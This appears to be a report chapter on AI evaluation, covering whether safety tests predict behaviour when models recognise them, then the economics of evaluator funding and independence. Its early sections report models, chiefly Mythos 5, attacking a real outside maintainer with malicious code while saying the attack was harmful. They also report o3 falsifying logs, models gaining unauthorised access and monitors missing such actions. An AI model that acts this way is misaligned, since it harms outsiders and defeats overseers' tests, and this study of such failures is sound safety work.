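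Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it attacked only because it thought they were simulated, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced its misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They tried nine amounts of added information and let the model continue 25 times with each, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

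With about four facts about the target added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking, and it did so in every run even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The replay was itself a simulation, so the added information was false and nobody was at risk. The model recognising this probably does not explain the result, because in a related test Mythos 5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its arguments were also one-sided. When asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and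 all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

An evaluator who only interviewed Mythos 5 about the attack would have passed a model that went on to carry it out. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

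Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios that offered a chance to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
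| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might well attack if the attack were easier. The institute could not tell whether the newer Anthropic models had low rates because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognising the test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

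GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it may have attacked more readily in testing than it would on the real internet. In 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model may behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. It can also be wrong about the stakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had in fact connected them to the open internet. They gained unauthorised access to real systems. The institute therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated, so awareness of testing mainly weakens the evidence from a pass.

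### Does a pass still predict behaviour in use?

The argument against behavioural tests usually has two premises and needs a third:

1. A pass is evidence of safety only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use.
2. Models can tell tests from use, and newer models do it better.
3. Unsafe models that recognise a test behave well enough to pass it.

If all three are true, passes lose value as models improve.

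It is hard to dispute that a system may behave differently when its conduct is being tested. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that evaluations must account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically if the results are to stay informative about deployment. This is less of a problem for demonstrated capabilities. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, the result is open to doubt because the model may have underperformed deliberately.

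*EvalDetectBench* supports the second premise. The third is the weak point, and it matters as much as the second. In the first section's example, 70% of systems are safe, and an honest test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Let r be the chance that an unsafe system recognises the test, and b the chance that it then behaves well enough to pass. Otherwise it passes 10% of the time, as before. The share of unsafe systems that pass is then

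10% + 90% × r × b

| Recognises the test (r) | Then behaves well (b) | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 96% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 73% |

Even if a model recognises nearly every test, this does no harm if it never acts on that recognition. There is good evidence that recognition rises with each generation of models, but the evidence on how often it changes their behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research wants evaluators without access to a model's internals to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects the result. That assumption goes beyond the evidence about current models, but it is more defensible as a rule about who carries the burden of proof when wrongly passing a model could be catastrophic. One outside organisation has already acted on a similar view. Heidari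 and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which it declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it was being tested often enough to make the tests unreliable.

### Defences and the access they need

Realistic tests are meant to lower r. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after they regenerated the last nine messages, how real a conversation looked still depended on which model had written the original. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but for a closed model the developer holds most of these. Realism is harder to achieve with agents, because they can explore their surroundings. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent in a sealed test environment that identified the institute by name and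 inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Realism can also be dangerous. The July exercise was realistic partly because it used the real internet, which is also why it reached outsiders. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard.

Evidence from real use avoids much of the problem because the model is not being tested. OpenAI reviewed samples of its traffic and confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. But this evidence comes only after deployment, and chances to do serious harm may be rare in ordinary traffic. Reviewers can also overlook incidents in large collections of records. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, it found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set that the search had not covered, which the company discovered while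 assembling transcripts to share with METR. Monitors can also miss a harmful action when the model's reasoning makes it sound legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents for this reason.

Researchers can also adjust the model's internals. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to Apollo Research. This is the most direct test of the third premise because it changes the model's apparent belief without changing the scenario. Hua and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tried the method on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. After the adjustment, it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But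 strong adjustments can damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues adjusted sometimes returned empty responses. A change in behaviour is convincing only if random adjustments of the same size do not produce it.

Checks during training can catch a model's awareness of being tested as it develops, while the model still writes it down. They are a poor basis for training the awareness away, because training directly against such reasoning could teach the model to hide it. In the log-falsification scenario, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of samples late in capability training and falsified logs or otherwise misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet say whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing such reasoning down.

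Outsiders can do all of this if a model's weights, training stages and records are public, but with a closed model they depend on the developer for most of it.

| Defence | What an outsider can do alone | What only the developer of a closed model can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | Build simulated scenarios and ask the model whether they look like tests | Real conversations in bulk; the full reasoning, to see whether the model noticed |
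| Evidence from real use | Study public incidents and conversations that users share | Usage logs and monitoring records |
| Editing reasoning or internal signals | Study open-weight models | Editable reasoning, internal activity and tools to adjust it |
| Checks during training | Study models with public training stages | Intermediate versions and training records |

Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its technical argument is sound, because outsiders who cannot vary a closed model's awareness of being tested must rely on the developer's account of how much that awareness matters. An evaluator with ordinary access can still publish, next to each safety score, how easily models recognise the test, as Li and colleagues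 advise.

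## What happens when the developer pays

Evaluators of frontier AI generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Auditors in other industries depend even more on the company they examine. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited company hired its auditor directly in every third-party audit market they knew of.

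An evaluator has *payer independence* if neither its fee nor its future work depends on its verdict. A developer can pay for an evaluation without biasing it if someone else picks the evaluator and the fee is the same whether the system passes or fails. An evaluator that charges nothing may still feel pressure if it could lose access to the developer's next model over a harsh report.

Payer independence removes a financial reason to bias the verdict, but it doesn't make an evaluator honest or expert. An honest evaluator reports what it believes even if it loses a client by doing so, and an expert one makes few mistakes. A government laboratory with a secure budget has no financial reason to favour anyone, but it may still be careless or lack expertise. Payer independence may matter even for people who mean to be fair, since Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that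 auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial.

### Why lenient evaluators win business

The case against letting developers hire their own evaluators rests on four premises:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator.
2. The developer prefers a pass to a fail.
3. If one evaluator is strict, the developer can go to another.
4. Receivers cannot tell a lenient evaluator's pass from a strict one's.

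If all four are true, lenient evaluators get more work, and strict ones have to relax or lose contracts. This can happen without bribery, because evaluators may start out honestly disagreeing about doubtful cases, and developers' choices then determine which evaluators stay in business.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes this argument about the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that several American bills would create. Developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, and Connecticut has already enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five. Supporters answer that the government could revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily. Weil replies that a government with the expertise to check the IVOs'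 verdicts would have little reason to outsource them.

Weil's reply is too strong, because checking a sample of an evaluator's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. But the checkers still need to know what a good evaluation looks like, and such experts are scarce. Weil's argument is stronger on liability shields, such as the one in California's failed SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. A shield makes passing more valuable to the developer, which gives it more reason to want a lenient evaluator.

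### Shopping among honest evaluators

Rating shopping can produce misleading passes even if every evaluator is honest. In a 2009 analysis of credit ratings by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, and the published ratings are too high only because the seller picks which ones to publish.

Suppose an unsafe AI system fails each honest audit 90% of the time, and its developer commissions up to five secret audits, stopping at the first pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, the system has a 41% chance of getting a pass. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five unsafe variants passes when each is tested once. The table shows the results for 700 safe and 300 unsafe systems, with safe systems passing each audit 95% of the time, as before.

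| Result | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Chance that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first audit | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| Passes a later audit after failing at least one | 35 | 93 | 27% |
| Any published pass | 700 | 123 | 85% |

A system that passes only after a failure is probably unsafe, but its certificate looks the same as any other. Publishing the number of attempts would therefore give people who rely on the certificate a lot of information. The calculation exaggerates the problem if auditors share methods and blind spots, because a system that fails one audit will then tend to fail the next.

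A developer gains from shopping for the best rating only when evaluators disagree, and Skreta and Veldkamp argue that evaluators disagree more about complex products. If the errors of two honest raters have a standard deviation of half a grade, the higher of their two ratings will be about 0.3 grades too high on average. With a standard deviation of two grades, it will be about 1.1 grades too high. Frontier AI is probably one of the more complex products, because evaluators have few settled methods and can read the same evidence in different ways.

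### When evaluators bend their own verdicts

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds raters who may lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. A rating agency receives an imperfect signal of which kind an investment is and proposes a rating to the issuer, the company selling the investment. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take every rating at face value. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

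An agency that receives a bad signal earns nothing by reporting it, because the issuer will not buy the rating. In simplified form, the agency gains by giving a good rating anyway if

fee > accuracy of the signal × chance that a bad investment defaults × cost to reputation

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the agency's signal is right 80% of the time, and a public failure costs the agency $10 million. If bad investments default 20% of the time, lying costs an expected $1.6 million and the agency stays honest. If they default only 10% of the time, the expected cost falls to $0.8 million and the agency lies. Ratings are therefore most likely to be inflated in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. An AI evaluator would face a similar temptation if wrongly passing a system rarely led to a visible accident.

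Competition between rating agencies does not solve this problem. Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of assumptions, two agencies serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings could give investors more information. With two agencies, the issuer has more chances to obtain a good rating, and it buys only the favourable ones. In a two-period version of the model, where the value of an agency's reputation depends on its future profits, one agency always serves the market better than two.

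In 2008, the main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still discard ratings they dislike unless every rating they request is made public. An agency with a guaranteed fee may also put less effort into accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues add oversight of its methods to the remedies.

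### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that these incentives matter, and that changing them helps, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The rules limited a team to 15 plants a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

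Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into the reformed system and left 240 under the old one for comparison. The reform had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Payment.* A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
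- *Re-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the team also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough for a plant to comply but not low enough to look suspicious.

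Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Treating a compliant report as a pass gives a real example of the likelihood ratio:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
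| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance that a passed reading was truly within the limit | 66% | 92% |

The last three rows assume that auditors made mistakes only in the plants' favour. Under the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The first section's invented example of a pressured test had a ratio of 1.6, so it was plausible.

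The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and 15 did so in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits across the two groups and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system. Incompetent firms, or firms that would lie under any arrangement, therefore cannot fully explain the old system's false reports.

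Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat's regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the fall is less certain, because a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping such readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

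The experiment's main limit is that it tested several reforms together. Plants in the reformed system lost the power to choose their auditor at the same time as auditors got a new payer, a higher fee and a chance of being caught if they misreported. The sample was too small to test each reform separately, so we don't know how much the change of payer alone mattered. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, and under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a re-check at one of their plants. These changes suggest that rewarding and checking accuracy each had an effect, although neither comparison was randomised. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a central pool would work if plants could still choose their auditor, or that higher fees would work without re-checks.

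Pollution auditors are also easier to check than AI evaluators. A second team can repeat a reading at the same pipe ten days later. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test, but nobody has an instrument that measures how safe a model really is.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Software now matches auditors to plants. The companies are paying again, but they no longer choose their auditors, and the price is fixed regardless of the verdict. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports no measurement of audit accuracy since then. Later trials by members of the team tested other policies, including a market in pollution permits in Surat and public star ratings for plants in the state of Maharashtra. As recently as January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that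 evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company was limited.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or an investment is to default. In the years before the financial crisis, agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many securities built from pools of loans, including risky home mortgages. Many of these securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The sellers had paid for the ratings, and an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating.

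A few large sellers also brought the agencies much of their work. In a sample of deals based on risky mortgages, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that there was "a lot of rating shopping" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

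Bolton and colleagues cite several studies that fit the theory. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the output of their risk models, usually upwards. He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers received more favourable ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of company ratings fell as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor.

But payment by issuers cannot be the whole explanation. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. If the fee alone corrupted ratings, the damage should have appeared decades earlier. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that securities became more complex, which gave issuers more to gain from shopping for ratings, while Bolton and colleagues emphasise the boom.

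The agencies may also have made honest mistakes. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that its data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate what happened. He had an interest in blaming the forecasts instead of the fees, but an agency paid by investors could have relied on the same data. Many investors also had little reason to check a rating, for instance because regulations required them to hold highly rated assets.

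A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. It compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, a pattern that any difference in the agencies' methods would not easily explain. Payment by issuers probably did distort ratings, by an amount that depended on how complex the product was, how much business one client controlled and how closely investors looked.

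### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

The best-known dispute over developer funding in AI concerned a mathematics test. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On December 20, OpenAI, which had paid for the problems, announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when other models managed less than 2%.

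The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* traced how the facts came out over successive versions of Epoch's paper, and Fortune (2025) reported the affair on January 21.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announces the benchmark in a paper that does not acknowledge OpenAI's support |
| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3's score, and a new version of the paper thanks OpenAI for its "support" |
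| January 2025 | Epoch confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has most of the solutions |
| April 18, 2025 | Epoch publishes its own, lower score for o3 |
| 2026 | Epoch's page on the benchmark states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it |

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. In its first reply to the forum post, Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding source. Epoch later added that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so consistently.

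OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more for the score. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so that it could test OpenAI's models independently, but it was still finalising this set in January, after OpenAI had announced the score. As commenters on the forum post noted, a developer that has the problems can, even without training on them, test successive versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Readers who compared o3's 25% with other models' 2% in December did not know that only OpenAI had the problems and could do this.

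Epoch's independent result did not settle whether this access had helped. The released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems, lower than OpenAI's own result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* took the lower score as a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks. However, Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the test.

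There is also no sign that Epoch adjusted a score to please its funder. It was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, and it published a much lower figure for OpenAI's model than OpenAI had. It lacked full payer independence, since OpenAI had commissioned further, harder problems and was therefore a source of future work. But the damage came from contract terms unrelated to the scores. They gave OpenAI early possession of the test and a say over when the public would learn of its role. Epoch might not have been able to build the benchmark without OpenAI's money, since it had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement. But it could have built the same benchmark on better terms, and it has said that it should have negotiated harder for them.

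### When developer-paid testing works

Many companies pay for honest tests of their own security. They hire "penetration testers" to try to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses they find. Brundage and colleagues describe this practice as mature and widely adopted, and some leading AI developers use conventional security auditors. A company that wants to find weaknesses before criminals do has no use for a lenient tester. But it may prefer a pass if it also wants to show the report to customers or regulators.

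Developer-paid certification can also work when customers care whether the certification is reliable. The Underwriters Laboratories mark has remained credible even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil argues that this is because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they insist on a reliable mark. The laboratory had also earned its authority in earlier decades, when it answered to fire insurers who lost money if it was wrong.

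Weil argues that frontier AI is different because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a rogue model. This is true of the gravest risks but not all risks. A bank that buys an AI system will suffer if the system leaks its customers' data or makes costly errors, so it has good reason to reject a worthless certificate. A developer-paid evaluation therefore deserves more trust on reliability and data security, where the customer bears much of the loss, than on dangers to outsiders.

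Evaluators can also resist pressure from a client if they have a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues expect this to work better in a market with a few large auditors than in Gujarat's crowded one. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reporting reliable.

Where none of this applies, the terms of the contract have to protect the verdict. The developer can still pay if someone else assigns the evaluator, the fee is due whatever the result, and every completed evaluation is disclosed. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, but they don't recommend a particular payer. Having someone else pay would reduce the evaluator's financial dependence on the developer more completely, although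 donors, governments and insurers have interests of their own. In the meantime, a receiver can learn much about a developer-paid pass by asking who chose the evaluator, whether the evaluator would have earned the same fee for a fail, and how many other evaluators the developer tried first.

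## Other payers: pooled funds, donors, governments and insurers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. METR works with both and takes no fee from either, while Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

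According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. It could lose some of that work, as well as Anthropic's business, if it reported that frontier models are unsafe, but its clients would also blame it for recommending a model that failed.

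OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that a developer might buy can have a reason to please that developer even if the developer isn't paying it for the evaluation.

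Evaluators that refuse fees still use the developer's resources. METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens", the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator who accepts them is not independent. This is a fair argument about tokens that METR spends on its own research and engineering, since it would otherwise have to buy them or do without. It is less so for tokens used to test the developer's own model, which are more like a car that a manufacturer lends to a crash laboratory. A donor or a pooled fund could remove the problem by paying the normal price for both kinds of use.

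### What a payer stands to lose

An evaluator can be wrong by passing an unsafe system or by failing a safe one. A payer's likely bias depends on how much it would lose from each mistake. Let q be the chance that a system is unsafe, A the payer's loss if an unsafe system passes, and B its loss if a safe system fails. The payer will want a pass if

q × A < (1 − q) × B

which is the same as q < B / (A + B).

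Suppose an unsafe system would cost the public $9 billion and holding back a safe one would cost $1 billion. The public should want a pass only if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10%. If the developer would bear only $1 billion of the harm but the whole cost of the delay, it will want a pass whenever that chance is below 50%, even if it is neither reckless nor dishonest.

A good payer needs the two losses to be in roughly the right proportion and large enough to justify paying for careful work. Their proportion determines the payer's bias, and their size determines how much the payer will spend on getting the answer right. Someone with $9 and $1 at stake wants the same verdict as the public but has no financial reason to pay for careful work.

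A competitor has the opposite bias from the developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A lab may gain customers when a rival's safe system fails a review, so it would judge harshly unless the two labs agreed to be lenient with each other.

### Pooled fees and neutral assignment

A pooled fund keeps an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that leading companies contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors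 who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a version with government oversight, which would work like this:

1. The federal government creates a clearinghouse and directly oversees AI auditing firms.
2. Auditors must meet minimum standards to gain accreditation.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the accredited auditors.
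4. When a developer is due for an audit, the clearinghouse decides which auditor does it.

An auditor that fails a developer's system would still get its next job from the clearinghouse, and the developer could not look for a more lenient replacement. The Gujarat experiment supports this design, although it tested several reforms at once.

The main weakness of a pooled fund is that membership is voluntary, so a developer can stay out if it expects a bad result or leave after getting one. If five developers each pay $30 million and one leaves after a harsh audit, the fund loses a fifth of its income. Individual auditors have little reason to worry about this, but the fund's managers do, so the pressure for leniency moves to the managers, who write the standards and choose the auditors. A compulsory fee would remove most of this pressure but would require a law.

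Koivula and Tlaie model their fund on TÜV, the German inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. Its members probably ran boilers themselves, so they could have lost their own property through a careless inspection and, through the shared insurance, one another's money. A pool of AI developers has less to lose from a careless evaluation, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

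Neutral assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years for one project. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. Until more organisations can do such work, a clearinghouse would often have only two or three candidates. A guaranteed stream of fees might attract new evaluators, which is one of the Federation's reasons for proposing it.

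### Donors

Donors usually ask for nothing from the developer, and they don't lose a client when a system fails an evaluation. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Critics reply that much of the money still comes from the AI industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He describes how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organisation. He cites, for example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, who previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity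 that funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that check on oil companies. He criticises the structure and how it looks to the public, but doesn't accuse anyone of skewing an evaluation's results.

Gyges makes a similar case about METR and Anthropic. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and according to Gyges its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient funded, and it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR's rule about employees' donations does not address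 this complaint, which is about investors.

Critics also worry about ideology, because some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors give heavily to AI safety. Curi reports that people have singled out individuals at METR for these ties and for their links to the companies they would be policing. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR helped investigate. One of the lead investigators is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

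These complaints imply different errors. A donor with a stake in Anthropic loses money if Anthropic fails an evaluation, and may gain if OpenAI does. A donor who gives because AI might cause a catastrophe will mind a missed danger more than a false alarm, and may prefer evaluators who share that view. The same donor can have both motives. A receiver therefore has more reason to worry about leniency when METR reviews Anthropic than when it reviews OpenAI, and more reason to worry about alarmism when the evidence is ambiguous.

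METR's published work does not show simple favouritism. METR reports that its staff found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But we don't know what an evaluator without these ties would have written, and nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's to test how donors affect AI evaluators. Bak-Coleman's comparison with the oil industry establishes a conflict of interest, but not how much it has affected any report.

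Donations can also stop. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so losing one donor could force an evaluator to cut most of its work. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that such money increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face breach, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy overall if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Some investors have moved their shares into charities, so they can't profit personally, but the charities will have less to give if the shares fall. An evaluator's budget may therefore still depend on the success of the companies it examines.

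### Governments

A government can pay evaluators from taxes and make developers cooperate by law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The clearest advantage of public evaluation is that the law can prevent developers from ending access, but a government loses this advantage if it relies on voluntary cooperation.

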